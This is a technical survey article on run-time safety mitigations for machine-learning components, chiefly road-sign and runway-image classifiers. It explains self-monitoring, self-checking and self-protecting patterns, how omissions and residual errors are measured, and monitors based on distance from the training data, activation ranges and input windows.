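# Self-monitoring, self-checking and self-protecting run-time mitigations for machine-learning components

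## The three patterns and the failures they address

Run-time mitigations for machine-learning components detect or contain wrong answers while a system is operating. A machine-learning component is part of a larger system and gets its behaviour from training on data. Examples include the software in a car that recognises road signs and a language model that drafts replies to customers. These components give some wrong answers even when their code has no bug, so engineers add checks that can take the system out of danger. The checks fall into three patterns. Self-monitoring compares operating conditions with those for which engineers validated the component. Self-checking estimates whether a particular answer is likely to be correct before the system uses it. Self-protecting limits what may enter, pass through or leave the component, however high its confidence score.

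### Wrong answers without a bug

A road-sign classifier behind a car's windscreen, for example, receives a camera image and outputs one label from a fixed list ("stop", "give way", "speed limit 50"), with a score for each label. To build it, engineers collected labelled photographs and ran a training algorithm that adjusted a neural network's parameters until the network's labels mostly matched the engineers'. The photographs replace the written specification used in ordinary software. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) points out that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

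Some inaccuracy is inherent in machine learning. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, SNCF and other firms, divides it into three parts. First, the family of functions that the network can represent may not contain the true one. Second, the training set is only a sample, so the function that fits it best may not be the one that fits the world best. Third, the training algorithm may settle on a local optimum and miss the best fit even to the sample. Reviewing the code would not reveal any of these errors. *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen et al., 2021) describes learned systems as faulty "not by design, but by paradigm", whereas design flaws are the main source of faults in traditional software.

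The data add troubles of their own. According to the National Academies, training favours common cases over rare ones, human annotators mislabel pictures, and a network can latch on to an accidental cue: one system for telling bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. Then there is whatever the world puts in front of the camera. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, sort the dangerous inputs by kind:

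- Familiar inputs that the network still gets wrong. The best network in their comparison reached close to 91% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which leaves about one picture in eleven with a wrong label.
- Novel objects. If a dog crosses the road and the network has no label for dogs, it cannot return a correct answer.
- Familiar objects under changed conditions, such as snow, night or a failing sensor.
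- Familiar objects in an unfamiliar guise, such as an overturned truck.
- Deliberate manipulation, such as black lines that someone paints on the road so that the network reads them as a lane.

Inputs unlike the training data are called out-of-distribution inputs. They are only part of the problem, as the first item on the list shows.

In a laboratory test, engineers can measure a classifier's errors because they have the correct label for every picture. A car on the road has no such labels, and if it had another dependable source for them, it would hardly need the classifier. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, notes that correct labels are often unavailable at run time, so engineers use proxies such as drift in the inputs or predictions. The network's own raw confidence score is a weak proxy. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*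 (Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues) cites a finding that a class of neural networks almost always gives high-confidence predictions far from the training data, where low scores are most needed.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

One could hope to test the classifier so thoroughly before release that nothing remained to catch. The difficulty is that a test measures the error rate on the test set, and the car does not drive through the test set. Delseny and colleagues work through a classical theorem that connects the two for classifiers with two possible labels. With probability at least 1 − ε, the error rate in operation is no higher than the error rate on the training data plus a margin δ, where

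δ ≤ C₁√(VC/N) + C₂√(log(1/ε)/N).

Here N is the number of training examples, VC is a measure of the model's complexity, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. For a deep network with VC around 10⁵, a margin of 10⁻⁵ requires about 10¹⁵ examples. The white paper notes that researchers have proved tighter bounds in some cases, but it still calls the approach practically intractable. The theorem also assumes that inputs in operation come from the same distribution as the training data, which a foggy week is enough to violate. Zoppi and colleagues think this assumption holds only for a small set of static, standalone systems.

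Safety targets are in failures per hour, so a safety engineer must convert even a trustworthy error rate before using it. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that errs once in a thousand cases. This detector would fail 0.06 times per hour in a city, with one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, with one obstacle an hour.

Testing is still useful, since a classifier that does badly on its test set is unlikely to do better in fog. But some assumptions cannot be checked before release. For example, designers can test a mechanism for detecting novel inputs only on the kinds of novelty they think of, and the National Academies conclude that nobody can check beforehand whether those resemble the ones it will meet in use. The run-time mitigations, like the models they protect, may therefore fail on inputs that nobody anticipated. *Planning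 for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter, advises treating a learned model as an unreliable component that may err "for unknown reasons at unknown times", and designing the rest of the system accordingly.

### Faults, errors, failures and safe states

Safety engineers have a vocabulary for this, built on a causal chain. A fault is a defect that some input can activate. An error is the incorrect functioning that results, and a failure is the departure of the whole system from the service it should deliver. For the road-sign classifier, the fault is the network's poor fit to signs in fog, the error is a wrong label on one particular image, and the failure is a car that drives across a junction without stopping. The fault may lie dormant for years of clear weather. Delseny and colleagues prefer a looser definition of a fault, due to the computer scientist Jean-Claude Laprie: the "adjudged or hypothesized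 cause" of a change of state that may lead to failure. The looser wording suits learned components rather well, since there is usually no defective line to point at. (Statisticians also say "error" for a model's average inaccuracy, which is the sense in the theorem above.)

Run-time mitigations try to stop errors from becoming failures, an approach called fault tolerance. They leave the underlying faults in place, whereas better training reduces them. As Myllyaho and colleagues explain, fault tolerance consists of detecting an error and stopping it from spreading. A system can stop an error by withholding a suspect answer, which is called an omission, but it then needs a fallback, something to do in place of using the answer. The fallback should lead to a safe state, a condition of the whole system in which the risk is acceptable.

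A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its specification allows it to operate. The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system designed for freeways in daytime and good weather. Such a system could block its own operation unless satellite positioning shows that it is on a freeway and a camera detects no fog. If the fog check is a learned component, it will sometimes be wrong too.

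How much a fallback can achieve depends on whether the system can reach a safe state. A train can do so by stopping. Railway control systems already treat a component that stays silent for many cycles as broken, and Zoppi and colleagues argue that a classifier able to withhold answers fits this scheme, since several omissions in a row lead to a stop. Systems that respond to trouble by moving to a safe state are called fail-safe. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so it has to be fail-operational, meaning that it continues to function after a failure, perhaps in reduced form. This requires more redundant hardware. Delseny and colleagues note that a system with two redundant units can detect a disagreement and switch to a safe state, while a system with three can stay in operation and possibly exclude the faulty unit.

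Many systems fall in between. A car can stop, but not instantly, and not safely in every lane. A small drone can land, but *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) warns that landing regardless of what is below may put it in trees or on a road.

### Three questions about a foggy stop sign

Self-monitoring checks whether the component is running under conditions for which the engineers validated it. The evidence may be the inputs, the component's internal state or the circumstances in which it runs. This evidence is only indirect because, as Ferreira and colleagues stress, some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. Self-checking assesses whether a particular output is likely to be right, and may use the component's scores or a second opinion. Self-protecting controls whether a particular input, internal value or output may pass at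 all. Myllyaho and colleagues mention an electric vehicle whose software caps the speed and steering angle regardless of the learned controller's output. The prefix "self" does not specify whether the check sits inside the component or beside it, which is a separate design decision.

Suppose the car approaches a stop sign at a junction in fog, and the classifier labels the grey, blurred image "speed limit 80". A self-monitoring mechanism measures the contrast of the image, finds it lower than in any image from validation, and raises an alarm. The car then slows down and stops relying on its sign reader. The mechanism would also have raised the alarm if the label had been correct, which would have been a false alarm. A self-checking mechanism looks at the scores, say 0.48 for "speed limit 80" and 0.41 for "stop", and withholds the answer. The car can then compare its satellite position with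 a map or ask the driver to take over, both of which Zoppi and colleagues suggest for road signs. This kind of check would have let the wrong label through if it had scored 0.98. A self-protecting mechanism applies a fixed rule, for instance that no sign reading may raise the car's speed within 50 metres of a junction. This rule blocks "speed limit 80" at any score, but it would not block a mistaken "give way", because that label doesn't raise the car's speed.

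### Where the names come from

The term "self-checking" comes from fault-tolerant hardware and software. Standards for transport systems often require components that test the quality of their own execution. According to Zoppi and colleagues, engineers usually replicate the hardware and compare the outputs, or run a library of tests at intervals, and they replace or repair a unit that fails. For software, the NASA tutorial *Software Fault Tolerance* (Torres-Pomales, 2000) lists "N self-checking programming" among the techniques that use several versions of one program. Each version has its own acceptance test, or a pair of versions check each other by comparison.

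Replication helps against hardware faults because two processors seldom suffer the same physical defect at the same moment. However, two copies of one trained network will normally give the same wrong label for the same foggy image. Myllyaho and colleagues left voting among identical copies out of their study because they saw no value in it. For classifiers, self-checking has therefore come to mean measuring trust in each prediction, for example by how far a score lies from the boundary between two labels.

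The term "self-protecting" comes from autonomic computing, a research programme that IBM launched in 2001 for computer systems that manage themselves under goals set by administrators. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) lists self-protection as one of four aspects of self-management, alongside self-configuration, self-optimisation and self-healing, and gives it two senses. In the first, the system defends itself as a whole against malicious attacks and against cascading failures that self-healing has not corrected. In the second, it uses early reports from sensors to anticipate and avoid problems. The working definition here keeps only the defensive sense and narrows it to limits around one component. Anticipation from sensor reports is closer to self-monitoring, and Kephart and Chess expect the elements of an autonomic system to monitor themselves continually.

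The term "monitoring" as used here comes mostly from run-time verification, a branch of computer science in which a monitor follows a program's execution and checks it against a formally stated property. Learned components rarely come with such a property. For example, nobody can write "the image contains a stop sign" as a formula over pixels. So the monitor most often compares current inputs or the network's internal values with a record of those from training.

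The literature uses these terms inconsistently, and the three definitions here are working definitions. Ferreira and colleagues use "safety monitor" for nearly everything that watches a learned component and triggers a reaction, and report that others use "safety kernel", "safety manager", "safety bag" or "emergency layer". *Guardauto* (2020), a protection system for self-driving software, uses "self-protection" for a loop that records a program's system calls, looks for anomalies and plans a response. Under the working definitions, the recording and the search for anomalies are self-monitoring. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) proposes four different patterns: runtime assurance, value overriding, function modification, and input partitioning and selection. Its runtime assurance pattern alone covers invalid inputs, deviant outputs and errant execution, so it overlaps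 with all three patterns defined here. *Physical AI* (2026) uses a more similar division into monitoring, action filtering and recovery, but recovery follows a triggered check, so it belongs to the fallback.

### Borderline cases

What a mechanism compares and what it then does are better guides to its pattern than its name or its position in the system. For example, a watchdog timer measures how long the component takes to run and raises an alarm when the time is unusually short or long. It is self-monitoring because it compares a running condition with the normal one, without examining the image or the label. Myllyaho and colleagues likewise group it with mechanisms that observe a model's inner workings. Run time is only indirect evidence of a problem, because a foggy image may take as long to process as a clear one.

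A detector of hostile inputs is harder to classify. It is self-protecting because its purpose is to keep manipulated images from reaching the classifier, but Zoppi and colleagues group it with detectors of out-of-distribution inputs, since both examine the image before the classifier runs. A fog detector, by contrast, reports that conditions have changed, and the car may slow down while still using the classifier's labels. If engineers connect the fog detector to a gate that rejects the image, the measurement is self-monitoring and the gate is self-protecting, though a designer could reasonably describe the combination as one device.

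The distinction between self-monitoring and self-protection is sharper inside the network. Delseny and colleagues describe a method that records the neuron activation patterns seen in training and raises an alarm if an unknown pattern appears in operation. This does not change the network's computation, so it is self-monitoring. A mechanism that clips unusually large activations to a permitted maximum is self-protecting, even if it never raises an alarm, because it changes the values the next layer receives.

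At the output end, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) proposes a "governor" that keeps a learned component within a safe envelope. One property it could enforce is a minimum confidence score. Under the working definitions, the governor falls under two patterns. A confidence threshold is self-checking, because it depends on how likely the answer is to be right, while a cap on speed is self-protecting. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning Components*, Vardal, Hawkins and Paterson (2024) train a second model that runs in parallel with the first and predicts the safety risk of the first model's output, and they test it on speed-sign images. Although they call this model a monitor, it is self-checking because it assesses individual outputs.

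Some mitigations combine two patterns. Engineers use autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, to remove noise from images before classification. Zoppi and colleagues describe a large difference between the original and the reconstruction as a symptom of a corrupted image, so checking for that difference is self-monitoring. Giving the classifier the cleaned image instead of the original is self-protecting.

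## How omissions, remaining errors and coverage are measured

A mitigation turns an error into an omission when it withholds a wrong answer, but it can also withhold correct answers that the system could have used. To count the two cases, engineers need a labelled test set or recordings labelled afterwards.

### Counting the omissions

Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023), in *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, set out a notation for this, and Zoppi and colleagues reuse it for classifiers that may decline to answer. Before mitigation, a classifier has an accuracy α and an error rate ε = 1 − α. The mitigation withholds a share φ of all answers, made up of wrong answers (φm) and correct ones (φc):

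φ = φm + φc

The residual error, εw = ε − φm, measures the errors that still get through, and the remaining accuracy, αw = α − φc, measures the correct answers that still get through.

Suppose a classifier reads 10,000 road signs and misreads 500 of them. A mitigation withholds 900 answers, of which 400 are wrong.

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | αw = 90% (9,000) | εw = 1% (100) | 91% (9,100) |
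| Withheld | φc = 5% (500) | φm = 4% (400) | φ = 9% (900) |
| Total | α = 95% (9,500) | ε = 5% (500) | 100% (10,000) |

The answer rate is 91%. The mitigation caught 400 of the 500 errors, so its error-detection coverage, φm/ε, is 80%. Only 44% of its 900 omissions (φm/φ) were justified, and the other 500 were false alarms. An ideal mitigation would have withheld only the 500 wrong answers.

Accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, which looks like a step backwards. In this scheme it can never rise, because withholding an answer does not correct it. (A mitigation that cleans up the input may turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the notation has no place for that.)

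The remaining errors can be expressed as a share of all inputs or of the released answers. The 100 wrong labels are 1% of all signs but about 1.1% of the released answers, εw/(1 − φ). *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the 1% "generalized risk" and the 1.1% "selective risk". Selective risk matters to someone who has received an answer, such as a patient given a diagnosis by the system. Generalized risk is easier for a safety engineer to convert into failures per hour.

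The two figures are close here, but one can fall while the other stays the same. If the mitigation withheld 900 answers at random, about 45 of them would be wrong. The residual error would fall from 5% to 4.55% of all signs, but about 5% of the released answers would still be wrong.

### Two meanings of coverage

In selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, "coverage" means the answer rate. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it as the probability mass of the inputs that the model does not reject. Safety engineers use the same word for the share of errors that a check catches. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) mention both traditions and trace "checker coverage" to the analysis of systems in which a checker watches a primary component. The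 sign reader's coverage is 91% in the selective-prediction sense and 80% in the safety-engineering sense.

Zoppi and colleagues remark that a component that withholds every output is never wrong, but is also useless. Its error-detection coverage is 100%, but its answer rate is zero.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One of their monitors compares each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images. When they added medium or strong noise, this monitor rejected every image. It therefore caught every error, but under medium noise the network would have been right on 40% of the rejected images. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable here because such corruption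 is relatively rare.

### Moving the threshold

Many mitigations produce a score for each answer, and the designer chooses a threshold τ. The system releases an answer only if its confidence score is at least τ. Raising τ never releases more answers, so it can catch more errors only at the risk of losing more correct answers. The sign reader might behave as follows at different thresholds (all rows but the 900 omissions are new assumptions):

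| Answers withheld | Of these, wrong | Answer rate | Error-detection coverage | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 5.0% |
| 300 | 200 | 97% | 40% | 3.1% |
| 900 | 400 | 91% | 80% | 1.1% |
| 2,000 | 460 | 80% | 92% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0% | 100% | undefined |

Catching each additional error takes more omissions as the threshold rises. The first 300 omissions catch 200 errors, the next 600 catch another 200, and the next 1,100 catch only 60.

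A risk-coverage curve shows the error rate among released answers (vertical axis) across the full range of answer rates (horizontal axis). *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes drawing one by keeping the most confident fraction of the test predictions, deferring the rest, calculating the error rate of those kept, and repeating this for every fraction.

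The right-hand end of the curve shows the classifier without mitigation, at an answer rate of 100% and, for the sign reader, an error rate of 5%. Moving left means withholding more answers. If the scores carry no information about correctness, the curve is a flat line at the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this line as its baseline. If every wrong answer scores lower than every correct one, the curve drops to zero at an answer rate of 95% and stays there at lower answer rates. Real curves usually lie between these two, and lower is better. Two curves can cross, so which method is better may depend on whether a car needs nearly all its answers or can do without a third of them. The far left of the curve is less reliable because it rests on a handful of answers, so a single confident mistake produces a spike.

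A designer can choose an operating point by setting either the answer rate or the error rate. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on scientific reasoning, fixes the answer rate at 80% or 90% and reports the resulting error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?*, on identifying molecules from mass spectra, also does the reverse. It sets a tolerable error rate, finds a threshold that should meet it, and reports the answer rate. It then checks the error rate on separate data, because a threshold that works on one sample may not work on another.

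Thresholds also don't transfer between classifiers. With the same threshold of 0.8 on the same data, Zoppi and colleagues found that one classifier withheld 62% of its answers and another withheld 0.1%. A curve measured on clear-weather images is a poor guide to performance in fog.

### Why AUROC does not settle the threshold

Researchers often summarize the quality of a confidence score with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of correct answers withheld at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen correct one, so it ranges from 0.5 for a score no better than chance to 1 for a perfect score.

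Joining the rows of the threshold table with straight lines gives the sign reader an AUROC of about 0.93. All the rows lie on the same curve and share that AUROC, so it can't be used to choose between 300 omissions and 2,000. A deployed system needs one fixed threshold. Ferreira and colleagues list a measure that fixes one, the share of errors caught when the system keeps 95% of its correct answers. With 900 omissions, the sign reader is almost exactly at that threshold, keeping 94.7% of its correct answers and catching 80% of its errors. However, 95% is a round number for comparing methods, and a particular car may need a different threshold.

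AUROC also ignores how often the classifier is wrong to begin with. Traub and colleagues propose a measure that averages the residual error εw over all answer rates. For answers that are simply right or wrong, it equals

(1 − AUROC) · α · ε + ε²/2.

At an AUROC of 0.9, this is 0.6% for a classifier that errs on 5% of inputs and 3.6% for one that errs on 20%.

The most common summary measure in selective prediction is the area under the risk-coverage curve. It reflects the classifier's accuracy but weights mistakes oddly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes it as the average of N error rates, starting with that of the single most confident answer, then of the two most confident, and so on up to all N. A mistake in the most confident answer therefore counts in all N rates. Among 10,000 answers, it weighs about 14 times as much as a mistake halfway down the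 ranking, compared with twice as much in the measure that Traub and colleagues propose.

This can change which method looks best. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, Traub and colleagues found that a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking than its rival still scored better on the area under the risk-coverage curve. The cause was a few confident errors on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels. There is a case for penalising confident errors heavily, since no practical threshold catches them, but such errors are not necessarily dangerous.

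### Weighing errors by their consequences

For a road-sign classifier, Guerin and colleagues point out, reading "speed limit 30" as "speed limit 20" is less serious than reading "stop" as "speed limit 30". An error count treats them alike. Their alternative gives each prediction two scores: a safety return for how safe the resulting situation is, and a mission return for how well the system gets on with its task. Three measures follow, each an average over inputs:

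- Safety Gain is the safety return with the monitor minus the safety return without it.
- Residual Hazard is the safety return of an ideal component, one that is always right, minus the safety return with the monitor.
- Availability Cost is the mission return without the monitor minus the mission return with it.

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored component, just as φm and εw add up to ε. If every released error reduces safety by one unit and every false alarm lowers mission performance by one unit, the three measures equal φm, εw and φc. For the sign reader, these are 4%, 1% and 5%.

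When errors are weighted unequally, a monitor with lower error-detection coverage can remove more of the hazard. Suppose that 20 of the 500 misread signs are stop signs, with a hazard of 1 each, and the other 480 are mix-ups between speed limits, with a hazard of 0.01 each. The total hazard is 24.8. A monitor that catches 400 of the speed-limit errors has an error-detection coverage of 80% but removes only 16% of the hazard. A monitor that catches all 20 stop-sign errors and 80 of the others has a coverage of 20% but removes 84% of the hazard. These weights are invented, and anyone doing a real safety analysis would have to justify their own. Counting every error equally is also a choice of weights, and papers rarely give reasons for it.

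Time is another reason why counts mislead. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relies on a network that detects pedestrians. In each run a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and across 53 runs the researchers disturbed the camera image with smoke, sun flare, noise and other faults. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detections were inconsistent from one frame to the next. They then scored the same monitor in two ways:

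| Basis of the score | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors with few false alarms, but it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%. A single false alarm adds little to a count of frames, but it stopped the car for the rest of the run. This makes the simulation harsher than real driving, where a car could continue after a needless stop. Even so, safety also improved less than one would expect from the error count.

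In some systems a false alarm can be dangerous. Guerin and colleagues also studied a drone that can no longer determine its position and must choose a landing zone from a camera image. The monitor re-examines each candidate zone at higher resolution and rejects those that appear to contain a road or a building. If none is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.805 and a Residual Hazard of 0.195 when measured by the unsafe candidates it rejected, but 0.108 and 0.212 when measured by where the drone would finally land. The Safety Gain was sometimes negative because rejecting a good zone can leave only worse ones. In the α, ε, φ notation, such a rejection would count only as a loss of useful answers, part of φc.

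System-level measures need a model of the whole system, usually a simulator. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulation revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed, but they warn that simulators also differ from the real world. There is also no standard procedure, so results from different papers are hard to compare. For example, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adopts the three measures but defines its own safety and mission returns.

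A study can report Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost without weighing the consequences of errors. Dario and colleagues calculate all three as simple counts for their runway detector. They count an image as an error if the predicted box overlaps the true runway too little, so a slightly misplaced box counts as much as a missed runway.

Their figures also show why it helps to calculate several rates from the same counts. Without monitors, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images in the ordinary test set. Three monitors together reduced the residual error to 10.5% of all images, at an Availability Cost of 31.1%. The monitors caught 48% of the errors but rejected 41% of the images, and random rejection at that rate would have caught 41% of the errors. The detector was still wrong on about 18% of the images they let through. Dario and colleagues used fairly simple monitors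 to illustrate a framework, and they conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

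## Self-monitoring: watching inputs, internal state and operating conditions

Self-monitoring mechanisms can measure many quantities, from an aircraft's position to the output of a single neuron. Engineers can specify limits for the aircraft's position, but the proper limits for a neuron's output have to come from data because nobody can specify them directly.

### What a monitor can observe

External conditions are the simplest to monitor. Dario and colleagues specify that their runway detector works only inside a cone-shaped approach path, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with the aircraft rolled no more than 10 degrees either way and with similar limits on four other quantities. Their monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against these limits before the network processes the image. They also had to discard about a third of the public training images because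 those images fell outside the same limits.

Engineers can verify such a rule as they would ordinary software, and can sometimes quantify its effect. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a component meant for use in Germany. If driving abroad accounts for half of all use outside the intended scope, and a location check detects 99% of it, the check detects 49.5% of all out-of-scope use. Engineers can measure how often a statistical novelty detector raises false alarms, but not how much out-of-scope use it will miss, because they have no representative sample of everything outside the scope.

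A rule can also check only conditions that are measured. The runway detector's specification requires clear daylight, but the images came with no weather data, so the monitor could not check for fog. Staying within the limits is also only weak evidence that an answer is right. The position monitor rejected 21% of the ordinary test images and caught 23% of the errors, barely more than random rejection would.

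The software resets a watchdog timer after each answer, and the timer raises an alarm if no reset arrives within a set period. This can catch a crashed process or an overloaded processor, but it cannot detect fog. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) list latency among the things a run-time monitor should cover, along with sensor data, context, data flow and the model's outputs. Naveed and colleagues mention slower answers as one effect of small changes in operating context.

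A monitor can detect poor conditions from the input. *Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes monitors for a Renault network that inspects welds on car axles. Tests with altered images showed that the network's performance fell sharply outside certain ranges of brightness and blur, and the limits of these ranges became the alarm thresholds. The French testing laboratory LNE then evaluated the monitors on 11,000 images. The monitors flagged 90 to 100% of the images with medium or heavy degradation but also raised many false alarms. LNE counted degraded images rather than wrong answers, so these figures don't measure how many of the network's mistakes the monitors caught.

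An autoencoder can screen images without a list of properties, such as brightness and blur, chosen in advance. In *Generatively Augmented Neural Network Watchdog for Image Classification Networks*, Bui, Amigo and Marks (2021) trained one on German traffic signs, so that it reconstructs signs well and other pictures badly. The "watchdog", which is a filter rather than a timer, accepts an image if the reconstruction's structural similarity to the original is at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. Four sample signs scored between 0.89 and 0.97. Four unrelated pictures scored 0.75, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.86, so one of them would have passed. Bui and his co-authors add a second classifier to catch such images.

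Some changes can be detected only by comparing many inputs. Hodge and colleagues contrast a lighting failure in a warehouse, which affects a robot's camera immediately, with crops that grow slowly around an agricultural robot. Each picture of the taller crops may look normal on its own.

Finally, a monitor can read the network's internal values. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, distinguishes three targets for monitoring: the input, the output and the "situation representation", meaning the network's internal representation of the scene. The paper argues that established monitors exist for inputs and outputs but not for the situation representation.

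### Distance from the training data

One common method measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The features are usually the activations of the last layer before the labels. Engineers run the training images through the finished network and calculate, for each label c, the mean feature vector μc. They also calculate a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For a new image x with features e(x), the monitor computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean:

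D²(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μc)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μc)

It raises an alarm if D² exceeds a threshold. The factor Σ⁻¹ gives little weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary a lot.

Suppose the sign reader has only two features and two labels. The mean for "stop" is (2, 2) and the mean for "give way" is (10, 2). Each feature has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 0.8, so an image with a high first feature usually has a high second one. Two new images arrive:

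| Features of the image | Ordinary distance to "stop" | D² to "stop" | D² to "give way" | Smallest D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 2.8 | 4.4 | 164.4 | 4.4 |
| (4, 0) | 2.8 | 40.0 | 57.8 | 40.0 |

Both images are the same straight-line distance from the "stop" mean. The image at (4, 4) follows the usual pattern, but the image at (4, 0) combines a high first feature with a low second one, which hardly ever happens in the training data. If the features of each label follow a normal distribution, 99% of familiar images have a D² below 9.2 from their own label's mean. With 9.2 as the threshold, only the image at (4, 0) raises an alarm.

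A real network has hundreds of features, which it learned in order to tell its own labels apart, so they may not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. Nothing in training had required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance separated unfamiliar from familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

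Even when the network has learned useful features, irrelevant ones can obscure them in the distance calculation. For four networks trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures, and AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. A designer can't normally do this, because it requires examples of the unfamiliar pictures in advance. The best directions for one unfamiliar collection also made detection worse on others. Detection improved only slowly as models grew. Even with the largest model tested, trained on internet-scale data, a detector that had seen both kinds of picture fell more than 5 points short of perfect separation on a hard test.

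### Ranges of neuron activation

An activation monitor uses recorded ranges of neuron values instead of a distance. In the basic version, engineers run the training images through the network and record the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a chosen layer, separately for each label. The ranges for each label form a box with one dimension per neuron. In operation, the monitor checks the neuron values against the box for the label the network assigns and raises an alarm if any value is outside its range. The comparisons take little computing time, and the designer does not have to choose a score threshold.

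The box ignores how features vary together. In the two-feature example, the training images of stop signs might range from −1 to 5 on both features. The image at (4, 0) lies inside that box, so the monitor accepts it, although its Mahalanobis distance was large. Designers can reduce this problem by clustering the training images and drawing a smaller box around each cluster. Several small boxes along the diagonal would leave (4, 0) outside.

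One odd training image can also stretch a box. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, note that a network usually gets a few of its own training images wrong (127 out of 50,000 in their example) and that these tend to be outliers. Leaving them out when drawing the boxes raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in the share of alarms that were justified. The gain is small, but this step adds no overhead at run time. Dario and colleagues do the same for the activation monitor on their runway detector.

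*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* proposes a monitor that checks whether the internal features on which the network's estimate depends are present. If they are absent, the system discards the estimate. An image of a runway approach could have ordinary pixel values and produce a confident output but still fail this check because nothing in the network responded to the runway.

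### Comparing a window of inputs with the training data

Distances and boxes judge one input at a time. SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced, compares groups of inputs. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes the workflow:

1. During training, store the distribution of each feature for each label, in the form of a function F(v) that gives the share of training inputs with a value of v or less.
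2. In operation, collect inputs in a buffer until there are enough of them, and group them by the label that the classifier gave them.
3. Calculate the same functions for the buffered inputs and measure their distance from the stored ones.
4. Resample the data many times to estimate whether chance alone could produce such a distance.
5. Trust the classifier's decisions if the distance is below a threshold.

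If the distance exceeds a threshold, SafeML calls for a person to intervene. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) lists applications in intrusion detection, automated driving and the inspection of wind turbine blades, and mentions a version that works on the last layer of a network instead of its inputs. The German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites the method. *Q-SafeML* (2025) notes that the threshold is still hard to tune.

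The length of the window matters as much as the threshold. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is a simple measure of the difference between two distributions. It is the largest vertical gap between the two functions F, and ranges from 0 to 1. Even when conditions have not changed, a window of n independent inputs shows some gap by chance. The gap exceeds about 1.36/√n in 5% of such windows, so this value is a natural threshold. A longer window allows a lower threshold and can reveal smaller changes.

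The price is delay. Suppose fog arrives suddenly and shifts a feature's distribution by a distance d, while the window slides forward one image at a time. After k foggy images, the window is a mixture, and the expected gap is only d·k/n. It reaches the threshold when k is about 1.36√n/d:

| Window length | Threshold | Images until the alarm, d = 0.5 | d = 0.2 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.27 | 14 | no alarm | no alarm |
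| 100 | 0.14 | 27 | 68 | no alarm |
| 400 | 0.07 | 54 | 136 | 272 |

At ten images a second, the short window responds to thick fog in 1.4 seconds and the long one in 5.4 seconds. Only the long window responds to light haze, and it takes 27 seconds. A designer can run several windows at once. If the monitor instead waits for a fresh buffer to fill, as in the workflow above, the delay can be as long as the buffer takes to fill.

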